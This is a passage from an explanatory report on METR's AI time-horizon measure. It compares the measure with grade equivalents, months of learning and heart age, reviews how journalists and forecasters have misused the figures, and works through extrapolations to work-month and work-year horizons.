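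The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem because its projects stay the same, and its scores have risen quickly. The top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which multiplied the odds of success by 27. GPT-6 Astra's score of 21% is still a tenfold increase in the odds from 2.5%. By comparison, OpenAI's odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks grew 2.9-fold in seven months, or about sixfold a year at that rate. Progress on real paid work is therefore not always slow, although a fixed set of projects leaves out some of the messiness of daily work inside a company.

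METR's investigation at Anthropic also gives reason for caution about Naam's conclusion. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's judgement that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Naam responds that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Even if METR is right, faster research overall doesn't show that agents can complete long assignments alone.

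The commentator Richard Hanania has since cited Naam's chart to answer a critic who inferred very short timelines from METR's trend and similar measures. The chart is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as the length of assignment a company can safely give to AI. It is weaker evidence that progress at work is slow, because the apparent pace depends on the chosen success rate and on how the assignments have changed.

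Agents can also be valuable to people who can't rely on them to finish a task. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. In a separate survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. A researcher can start several agents at once and use whichever results are good, so a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks may be more useful than it sounds.

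## Experiments on how people understand results stated in time

Evaluators report results in hours because they expect people to understand hours more easily than a percentage or an index. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the public or officials understand AI time horizons. The evidence so far is anecdotal. In January 2026, a main author of METR's original paper wrote of often seeing people misinterpret the work, including by overstating its precision.

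Schools and doctors were converting scores into time long before AI evaluators were. They say that a child "reads at a sixth-grade level", a teaching method adds "two months of progress", or a woman of 57 has "the heart of a 64-year-old". Researchers have tested how teachers respond to months of progress and how patients respond to heart ages. Grade levels have long confused people.

### Grade equivalents

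A grade-equivalent score is the school grade and month in which a pupil's test score would be typical. A score of 6.2 means the second month of sixth grade, when American children are 11 or 12. Age equivalents use years and months of age, as in "a reading age of 11 years 3 months".

To make the conversion, a test publisher can give one test to pupils in several grades and find the average score in each. Suppose a third-grade reading test has 40 questions and produces these averages in the second month of the school year:

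| Pupils | Average score | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 20 | 3.2 |
| Fourth grade | 27 | 4.2 |
| Fifth grade | 31 | 5.2 |
| Sixth grade | 34 | 6.2 |

A third-grader who gets 34 questions right has a grade equivalent of 6.2, meaning the child did third-grade work as well as a typical sixth-grader would. Nobody can tell from the score whether the child could follow a sixth-grade science book, because the test contained nothing that hard. A textbook from Open Textbooks describes grade equivalents as popular and seemingly easy to understand, but typically misunderstood as showing that a child can do work at that grade level.

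A grade equivalent sometimes compares a pupil with older pupils who took a different test. In an example from SUNY Cortland, ninth-graders in the third month of the year average 50 on the ninth-grade test, so a sixth-grader who scores 50 on the sixth-grade test gets a grade equivalent of 9.3.

The amount each correct answer adds also varies along the scale. In the table, moving from 3.2 to 4.2 takes seven more correct answers, but moving from 5.2 to 6.2 takes only three. One lucky guess therefore adds about a month and a half between 3.2 and 4.2, and more than three months between 5.2 and 6.2. METR's scale has a similar weakness between 2 and 30 minutes, where a few extra passes can greatly lengthen an agent's horizon.

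Experts have objected to grade equivalents for decades. The International Reading Association passed a resolution urging testers to "abandon the practice of using grade equivalents" to report performance. MetaMetrics, the company behind Lexile, dates the resolution to 1981 in one document and 1991 in another. The company sells a competing scale, so it has a reason to publicise the criticism. But SUNY Cortland quotes a 1990 textbook as saying that most educators and psychologists think nobody should use these scores.

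The warnings have had limited effect. *How we should better comprehend 'grade-level' reading* (Reinking and Smagorinsky, 2026) describes people still asking whether 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level and whether reading scores have fallen by a whole grade since the pandemic.

### Months of progress

Education researchers usually report how well a teaching programme works as an effect size. This is the difference between the average scores of pupils with and without the programme, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. Few teachers know what to make of an effect size of 0.13, so researchers often convert it into time:

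years of learning = effect size ÷ typical growth in one year

If a programme has an effect of 0.14 and pupils normally improve by 0.36 in a year, the effect equals 0.39 of a year's progress, or 3.5 months of a nine-month school year.

Matthew Baird and John Pane of the research organisation RAND argued against this conversion in RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019). They compared it with three alternatives, using data on a programme in 100 American schools. An effect of 0.13 could become any of these statements:

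| Conversion | Result |
|---|---|
| Years of learning | 0.22 extra years |
| Comparison with a known gap | About one fifth of the gap between Black and white pupils |
| Percentiles | An average pupil moves up about 6 places in 100 |
| Threshold | 3 percentage points more pupils reach the "proficient" level |

Baird and Pane judged the conversions on six criteria, including whether the results stay within a plausible range and whether different ways of calculating them agree. Years of learning did well only on ease of interpretation. They ranked it last and recommended percentiles.

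The main problem with measuring effects in years of learning is that pupils' growth slows as they get older. In the American reading data that Baird and Pane used, typical growth is 1.52 standard deviations between kindergarten and first grade, 0.36 between third and fourth grade, and 0.06 between 11th and 12th grade. An effect of 0.14 standard deviations therefore equals less than a month of learning for the youngest pupils and more than two years for the oldest.

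The results become absurd when growth is close to zero. For 11th-grade reading, different versions of the calculation ranged from a gain of 37 years to a loss of 276 years. In the percentile versions, the same result was a fall of 8 or 9 points. Even for grades 1 to 10 combined, the reading effect ranged from 0.23 to 1.13 years, so researchers could make a programme look up to five times as good by their choice of method.

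Doubling times can fail for the same reason, as they did on the nearly flat success curve that Mertens and colleagues found.

Baird and Pane also warned that people may draw unsupported conclusions from time units. A school official who hears that a programme adds a third of a year might expect to save a third of the annual budget. The study does not support that expectation, because the researchers never tested what would happen if pupils spent more or less time at school.

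### The same result in five wordings

*How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?* (Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis, 2021) tested how teachers respond to each conversion, which Baird and Pane did not do. The paper reports two studies, each with 250 teachers in England, in which one effect, 0.15 standard deviations on a national mathematics test for 10- and 11-year-olds, was described in five ways.

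In one study, teachers saw all five descriptions together and rated how informative each was, from 1 to 7. In the other, the researchers put each description on a separate page and presented them as five different programmes with the same cost and duration. Teachers then rated how effective each programme was.

| Description | How informative | How effective |
|---|---|---|
| Two additional months' progress | 5.00 | 4.89 |
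| Pass rate of 83.2% instead of 79% | 5.19 | 4.43 |
| 56% of pupils in the programme scored above the other group's average | 3.32 | 4.19 |
| An average pupil gains 6 percentile points | 3.33 | 4.10 |
| Average score of 106.1 out of 120 instead of 105.0 | 4.74 | 3.24 |

71% of teachers rated the programme above the midpoint of the scale when the description was in months, compared with only 20% when it was in test scores. Teachers who knew the test very well were affected too. The pattern was much the same when the researchers counted only the first description each teacher saw, so it did not come from teachers comparing descriptions.

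Teachers rated percentiles 3.58 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 5.19 for months. Baird and Pane had recommended percentiles for their good statistical properties.

Lortie-Forgues and colleagues think test scores probably gave teachers the most accurate impression, because teachers know that scale well. If so, stating the effect in months led teachers to expect too much. But there is no correct rating for an effect of 0.15, and a gain of 1.1 points out of 120 may look smaller than it is. The experiment is strong evidence that the unit changes people's judgement, but much weaker evidence about which unit makes their judgement accurate.

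They recommend giving months and test scores together. Reporting guidelines for medical trials contain similar advice, because "cancer cases fell by 50%" and "cancer cases fell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000" can describe the same result but leave very different impressions.

### Heart age

Studies of heart age can test accuracy more directly, because researchers can compare patients' beliefs about their risk with the risk a medical model calculates. A person's heart age is usually the age at which someone with ideal blood pressure, cholesterol and so on would have the same risk of a heart attack or stroke.

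*Should heart age calculators be used alongside absolute cardiovascular disease risk assessment?* (Bonner, Bell and colleagues, 2018) describes a 57-year-old woman with raised cholesterol. A New Zealand calculator put her five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 4%. A woman with ideal measurements would reach that risk at 64, so the 57-year-old's heart age was 64. The British National Health Service's calculator gave her a heart age of 60, because it used a different risk model and different ideal values. For an obese 48-year-old woman, one calculator gave a heart age below 48 and the other gave 49.

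Most people do not have ideal measurements, so most get a heart age above their own age, as did 79% of the first 1.4 million users of the British calculator. Someone who assumed the comparison was with an average person would wrongly conclude that their heart was in worse condition than most.

Bonner, Batcup and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions Using Heart Age for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Communication*, reviewed five online experiments with 5,514 participants. One was their own study, *Is the “heart age” concept helpful or harmful* (Bonner, Jansen and colleagues, 2015). It randomly gave 570 Australians either their heart age or their percentage risk over five years. The two groups remembered their results equally well at first, but two weeks later 32% of the heart age group could still give the exact figure, compared with 16% of the percentage group.

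Most of these participants were at low risk, but those who received a heart age were more likely to think their risk was moderate or high, and they found the result less credible. In a Dutch experiment where 727 people saw hypothetical results, heart age also raised perceived risk and worry. But a British experiment with 413 people found no overall difference in perceived risk, worry or credibility.

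Someone could remember their heart age and still misjudge their risk. A heart age of 64 might alarm a 57-year-old woman, but a 4% risk means that 96 out of 100 women like her would have no heart attack or stroke in the next five years.

Percentages can mislead people too. In another British study in the 2021 review, many patients thought that only a risk above 50% was high, so a smaller figure did not worry them. Heart age often made a stronger impression in interviews, but some patients did not know what to do with it. *They are saying it's high, but I think it's quite low* quotes a 62-year-old man who asked "What does that actually mean?" after learning that he had the heart of someone about ten years older.

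Giving people both a percentage risk and an age may help. In *The Impact of Health Literacy–Sensitive Design and Heart Age*, Bonner, Batcup and colleagues (2022) randomly gave 859 Australians their percentage risk either alone or with their heart age. About 87% of each group correctly identified their risk as low, medium or high. With heart age, 8.0% overestimated their risk, compared with 5.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding heart age made the information seem slightly less credible, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.1.

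Four weeks later, 11% of those who had seen both figures and answered the follow-up survey remembered their exact heart age, and 6% remembered their exact percentage. Heart age was easier to remember, but most people remembered neither number exactly. The trial had no group that saw heart age alone, so it can't show how much confusion the percentage prevented.

The name of the unit can also matter. In an experiment with 174 young adults, those who received a "fitness age" were less willing to improve their diet and exercise than those who received a heart age or a percentage.

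People may also use a well-known measure for a decision it was not designed for. Heart age is meant to encourage healthier habits, while doctors need the actual risk to decide whether medication is worthwhile. EMJ's *The Impact of Heart Age on Treatment Decisions* describes a study of more than 370,000 New Zealand patients, which suggests that treating heart age and actual risk as interchangeable may lead to inappropriate treatment. The 57-year-old woman's result from the British calculator included advice that she might need both cholesterol and blood pressure medication, although her risk was low and her blood pressure was normal.

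### What makes a figure in time understandable

Familiar units attract attention and can help people remember a result. Teachers found months easy to understand, and patients often remembered their heart age better than a percentage. But people can remember a result or find it easy to understand and still misinterpret it, so an evaluator who asks readers only whether a chart was clear will not learn whether they understood it correctly.

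It also helps to say whose working time is meant. A manager who sees only "two hours" may imagine an experienced colleague's two hours instead of a newcomer's. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on explaining the risk of broken bones, suggests the wording "your skeleton has the fracture risk of an average 75-year-old", which names both the quantity and the comparison group. A similar sentence for GPT-5 would be "it completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a little over two hours".

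The teacher experiments also support giving success rates at fixed task lengths, because these resemble the pass rate. Teachers rated the pass rate about as informative as months, and it led to lower ratings of effectiveness. An evaluator could use GPT-5's success curve to report that the model completes about two thirds of one-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks, which keeps the hours while also showing how often it fails.

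The reasons for showing uncertainty come more from statistics than from experiments on readers. Baird and Pane point out that converting an effect into years adds uncertainty, because typical growth is also an estimate, and that researchers usually leave out this extra uncertainty. None of the heart age or teacher experiments described above tested whether people make better judgements when they see a range. Still, a range can be easy to read. For GPT-5's horizon on TH1, an evaluator could write "about two hours, but possibly anywhere from one to nearly five".

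Evaluators can present a result in layers when one sentence can't hold all the details. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a 2026 project that tests how AI models affect people, starts with a plain-language "AI Nutrition Label" for each model. Readers who want more can compare models or look at individual measures and test scenarios. A report of a time horizon could likewise start with one sentence, then give success rates at several task lengths, and then show the full curve.

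### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A third-grader with a grade equivalent of 6.2 did as well on the test as the average sixth-grader. An agent with a two-hour time horizon hasn't matched a person in this way, because it fails half of its attempts at two-hour tasks. Interpreting its horizon as "equal to a person working for two hours" is therefore even less accurate than interpreting the student's grade equivalent as "can do sixth-grade work."

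People also know a lot about other people. A teacher can guess much of what else a child who reads well can do, because children's abilities tend to develop together. Such guesses are less reliable for AI. A person who can complete a 12-hour programming task will rarely fail one that takes a few minutes, but Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes does.

METR's hours have a firmer basis than months of progress in one respect. Baseliners actually spent those hours on most of the tasks in TH1, whereas nobody tests a figure of two months' progress by giving pupils two extra months of school. This advantage shrinks as evaluators rely more on estimated times for long tasks.

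Existing AI experiments on the public have not tested how people understand results stated in working time. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, for example, reports a March 2024 experiment that randomly assigned respondents to be told that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to be given no date. Those given early dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant ones. This suggests that a striking time figure may not change people's views much, but a date of arrival is easier to understand than a time horizon.

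*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) examined how descriptions of an AI model's capability affect users. It controlled which model people used and found that their ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. A headline figure of 16 hours might similarly influence people's opinion of an agent's work, though the study did not use hours.

Directly testing how people understand time horizons would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly show people GPT-5's 50% horizon alone, both its 50% and 80% horizons, or its success rates on one-hour and eight-hour tasks. They could then ask how often GPT-5 would complete tasks that take a person 30 minutes or four hours. METR's original curve gives about 78% and 39%. Anyone who took the 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes as a strict limit would answer close to 100% and 0%.

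## How the figures are used in news, forecasts and policy

In April 2026, a New York Times feature on METR, reprinted in The Indian Express, described investors studying METR's time-horizon chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or tapering off. It said it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote in 2025 that the benchmark was many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

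MIT Technology Review has called METR's time-horizon graph "the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to Newsroom America, the magazine attributes the misunderstanding to the complexity of METR's measures. Most of the published mistakes come from omitting or misstating one of the five details needed to interpret a time horizon.

### Running time and reliability

METR's chart measures tasks by how long they take a person. An AI agent might complete a one-hour task in ten minutes, or go wrong in the first minute. Ian King, who writes a newsletter for the investment publisher Banyan Hill, instead explains the chart as a record of how long AI can keep working before it makes mistakes. In an undated piece, he writes that AI could stay on task for a few seconds in 2019 and for about an hour by 2025.

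The New York Times feature makes a milder version of the same mistake. It says people wanted to know how long agents could work before getting stuck. The next sentence asks whether agents could handle tasks that take a human a few minutes or a few hours, which is what METR measures. Most readers would think the two questions are the same.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an online summary of METR's research dated 2 April 2026, says the latest models solve "8-hour expert tasks in under two hours". METR does not publish running times. The claim may combine two other figures in the summary, a horizon of about two hours for o3 and a longest task of eight hours. A two-hour horizon means that o3 completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it would fail most eight-hour tasks however long it ran.

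Confusing a model's time horizon with how long it can run can also make AI look weaker than it is. Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours, when METR's estimate of the time horizon for the company's best model was just under five hours. A reader who took the horizon as a limit on running time would conclude that one of the figures was wrong.

The New York Times feature also says that the length of task an agent could "complete reliably" was doubling about every seven months. That doubling time is for the 50% horizon, and few people would call a 50% success rate reliable. The growth rate is still right, because the 80% horizon grew at almost the same pace in METR's first data, but the 80% horizon is much shorter. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives the strongest model in the TH1.1 data a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours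 at 80%. (Naam puts the second figure at 4 hours.) By the paper's figures, a company that treated 17.4 hours as the reliable length would assign tasks more than five times too long, even if it could accept one failure in five.

### Whose work, and how much of it

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked at social media posts about METR's 2025 paper. The posts treated the paper's results as if they applied to tasks in general, which the paper did not claim. None of the tweets that Marcus and Davis saw considered that a graph about software might not hold for other kinds of thinking.

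The same error was still common in late 2026. On 22 November Faisal published an article under a headline that began "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work". The second half of the headline adds that AI fails "the judgment test", which the article explains. Someone who saw only the first half would have no reason to think the claim was about software. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, puts this error first in a list of myths about the chart, describing it as the belief that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. The New York Times feature correctly tells readers that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace.

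The feature is less clear about whose time METR measures. It says that METR hired expert software developers and recorded how long the "human expert" took, so a reader will probably imagine someone who knows the project well. METR is partly to blame, because the definition at the top of its results page also refers to a "human expert". The page explains only further down that these people had little context for the tasks.

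At the ratios METR found on its own software, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. A manager who takes "12 hours" to mean a day and a half of a senior engineer's time is therefore imagining a much bigger job. "New hire" or "freelancer" would describe the person doing the task in that time better than "expert".

Faisal's headline is also ambiguous, because a week's worth of work could mean forty one-hour jobs, which METR would count as a one-hour task done forty times. The article itself correctly refers to tasks that take a person about a work week, so the ambiguity is only in the headline.

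An agent with a one-hour horizon and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's should complete about twenty of forty one-hour jobs, which could be very useful to a company with a backlog. But its chance of completing a single 40-hour task is about 5%.

### A number without its range

On 17 March 2026 Thompson wrote that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take humans more than 14 hours, according to METR's February announcement. Thompson specified the kind of task and made clear that the hours were human working time, but omitted the success rate and the confidence interval. The figure was also out of date, because two weeks earlier METR had corrected its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours.

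A two-hour change is small compared with the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee's article of 2 April handled the same figure better because it gave the interval, although it first listed 12 hours without a success rate.

Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours" had an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert, citing The Decoder. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Most people who repeated the 16-hour figure in May, including some of METR's critics, left out the interval.

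A horizon can depend on a small number of results. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 59 minutes even though it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The post objects to drawing conclusions about the date of AGI, or about competition between the United States and China, from just 14 samples.

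### Official reports and company commitments

The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on AI for policymakers and has the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, introduced an update to it in October 2025 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that between January and August, the software and related research tasks the best systems could complete "with 50% reliability" had lengthened from about 40 minutes to over two hours, measured by the time a human would take.

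That wording guards against most of the mistakes above. It leaves out which people METR timed, how it marked the work and how uncertain the figures were. But Bengio and colleagues warned that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real use. They added that success rates on realistic workplace tests, such as simulated customer service, were still below 40%.

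The Safety Report presents figures in hours as evidence and does not require anyone to act on them. The same is true of the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cybersecurity tasks.

OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Its November report gives success rates grouped by how long the tasks take people, as well as researchers' spending on agents, a median of $2,400 a day in October at list prices. Requiring companies to publish figures like these would let regulators monitor them, but it would not by itself limit what a company could train or release.

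Anthropic has set itself a threshold that is also stated in time. As Rodriguez describes it, the company will reach the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. These are calendar years of progress at the earlier pace, so they can't be converted into hours of human work. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR's best guess is that AI was responsible for around 80% of the doubling in pace METR found for October.

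A legal threshold in human hours would be difficult to apply. Suppose a law required extra safety tests for any model with a 50% horizon above three hours. GPT-5 would have been exempt in December 2025, at 2 hours 18 minutes, and covered in January 2026, at 3 hours 34 minutes, because METR had changed its tasks. If the law had used the lower end of the confidence interval, GPT-5 would have been exempt both times. The law would have to specify which version of the task suite and which number to use, and how to treat models that saturate the suite.

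### From a work week to a work year

Forecasters often extend the trend until it reaches a work month (167 hours) or a work year (2,000 hours). The calculation has two steps. The first is to find how many times the starting horizon must double:

log₂(2,000 / 40) = log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings

The second step is to multiply the number of doublings by the doubling time. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 40 months if it doubles every seven. The dates in the table assume a 40-hour horizon in November 2026.

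| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| Work year | 5.6 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |

Malo and colleagues used METR's TH1.1 results to ask when companies might build software for themselves instead of buying it. They fitted one line to the leading models since 2023, with task length doubling every 129 days, and another to those since 2019. At 50% success, the first line reaches tasks that take a person a work month in September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028, and the second reaches them in November 2028.

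Requiring 80% success makes the dates later. The two lines then reach a work month between September 2028 and August 2030, and a work year between January 2030 and August 2032. Malo and colleagues call these dates an extrapolation and not a forecast. They also note that their ranges cover only the variation among models and leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

Some earlier projections were too fast and others too slow. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page by dmccreary, started from five hours in November 2025 and assumed a doubling every seven months, which gave 40 hours in August 2027 and 1,280 in July 2030. If the work-week figure that Faisal reported in November 2026 is a 50% horizon, the horizon doubled about every four months and reached 40 hours nine months earlier than the page projected.

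The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast that AI would progress faster than it has. According to Naam, in the fast scenario of the group's 2025 forecast, AI would be completing months-long software tasks by now and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes having to revise a forecast within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. After METR measured Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra guessed more than 100 hours. A work week is at the top of the January range and well short of the revised guess. TH2 has different tasks, so it is only a rough test of either forecast.

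Malo and colleagues also fitted a trend line to the horizons of the leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The dates in the table depend on the doubling time staying constant. This assumption matters most, because each extra month of doubling time delays the work year by 5.6 months. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in November 2026 was 20 hours instead of 40, every date in the table becomes one doubling later, which is 3.6 or seven months depending on the doubling time used.

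The calculation also assumes that each doubling takes equal progress, whether from 40 hours to 80 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, and evaluators will find it hard to check for tasks of 1,000 hours or more. Timing one person on one 2,000-hour task would cost $150,000 at $75 an hour, and that person might fail, so any horizon of a work year will almost certainly rest on estimated times.

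It is unclear whether many year-long tasks exist. Cotra argues that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging task among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and companies nearly always break up projects that take several years of work. Cotra compares such projects to a school mathematics test with 100 questions, which is 100 tasks of 30 seconds each.

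If that is right, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the parts. The horizon could then grow from weeks to years much faster than a constant doubling time implies. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

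A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. This would change little for the tasks in TH1.1, since one person is about as fast as a team on most of them. But a team's calendar time and one person's working time could differ greatly for a 2,000-hour project, and a forecast would be hard to interpret if the forecaster did not state which measure it used.

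### Marcus's objections

In May 2026, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responded to a wave of alarmed posts about Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon. Marcus accepted that the model was very good at coding and, for the sake of argument, that METR had drawn the graph carefully, but objected to the conclusions people drew from it.

Marcus's main objection is that 50% is a low bar. Unreliability has been the central problem with generative AI, and Marcus thinks a graph based on 50% success does not address it at all. This is a fair warning about delegating 16-hour tasks, but it is overstated, because success on shorter tasks normally rises as the horizon lengthens. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, moving the 50% horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 16 hours would raise success on one-hour tasks from 66% to 91%. The gain would be smaller if newer models have flatter curves, so it is worth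 asking for the 80% horizon as well.

Marcus also dismissed the worry that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph, because the suite still had plenty of tasks that the model completed less than 80% of the time. This argument holds for the 80% horizon but not for the 50% horizon, which TH1.1 could no longer measure well.

Marcus repeated the earlier criticism about the range of tasks, arguing that a 16-hour horizon on software does not show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Marcus expected Mythos Preview to score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, reached 41.3% six months later. That result does not show whether the prediction about Mythos Preview was right, but it does show that low scores on that kind of work did not last long.

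The objection most relevant to forecasts is what Marcus calls the trillion-pound baby fallacy. A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling until it leaves for college. One commentator joked that the trend would lead to a time horizon of 580 times the age of the universe. Marcus lists things that could slow the trend, including shortages of energy and chips, and the difficulty of applying methods that work in coding to problems where nobody can formally check the answer.

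No exponential trend in task length can continue forever, so Marcus must be right eventually. But his argument does not show when growth will slow, and the November update found no sign that it had. The forecast that task length will reach a work year requires only 5.6 more doublings, about half as many as separated GPT-2 from o3. Rejecting it requires a reason to expect a slowdown within the next few years. Much long work has no automatic marking, which is a more specific reason than the baby comparison.

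### The case for a readable measure

Defenders of the time horizon mostly accept that it is imperfect but ask what people would use instead. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that ordinary benchmarks are of little use in forecasting AI models that will get nearly everything right on today's tests, because tests hard enough for those models do not exist yet. Human time provides a single scale that forecasters can extend to future models.

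*AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time* says METR's graph has both a meaningful vertical axis and a fairly predictable trend, which measures of AI progress rarely combine. The same post calls the graph frustrating because it doesn't explain why the line goes up, which makes it hard to know when to trust the graph. According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project has called the graph the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Cotra considers human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

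The published mistakes weaken this defence somewhat. Writers at major publications found the unit so intuitive that they did not check what it measured, whereas nobody imagines an employee when reading an index score. But most of the mistakes came from missing words, and a few more words would have corrected them. A policymaker cannot tell what kind of work a score of 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index represents, however the score is worded.

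Marcus and the defenders are also partly talking about different uses. The defenders want to follow progress over several years, and hours are a reasonable way to do that. But hours are a poor basis for deciding whether to give an agent a particular job, and Marcus's warnings about reliability and other kinds of work matter more for that decision.

### A statement for a policy brief

A brief that quotes a horizon should use a model for which all five slots can be filled. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra does not qualify as Faisal reports it, because the article gives neither a success rate nor a range. Anyone who wants to use it should look for both in METR's own report by Kinniment and colleagues. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR has published enough to write the following:

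> METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model released in February 2026, succeeds about half the time on self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take skilled professionals new to the project about 12 hours. The model used tools that METR chose, and success means reaching a set score, usually on an automatic test. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, and some of the human times are also estimates. For tasks on which the model succeeds four times out of five, the figure is a little over one hour. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can run unattended, and they do not apply to other kinds of work.
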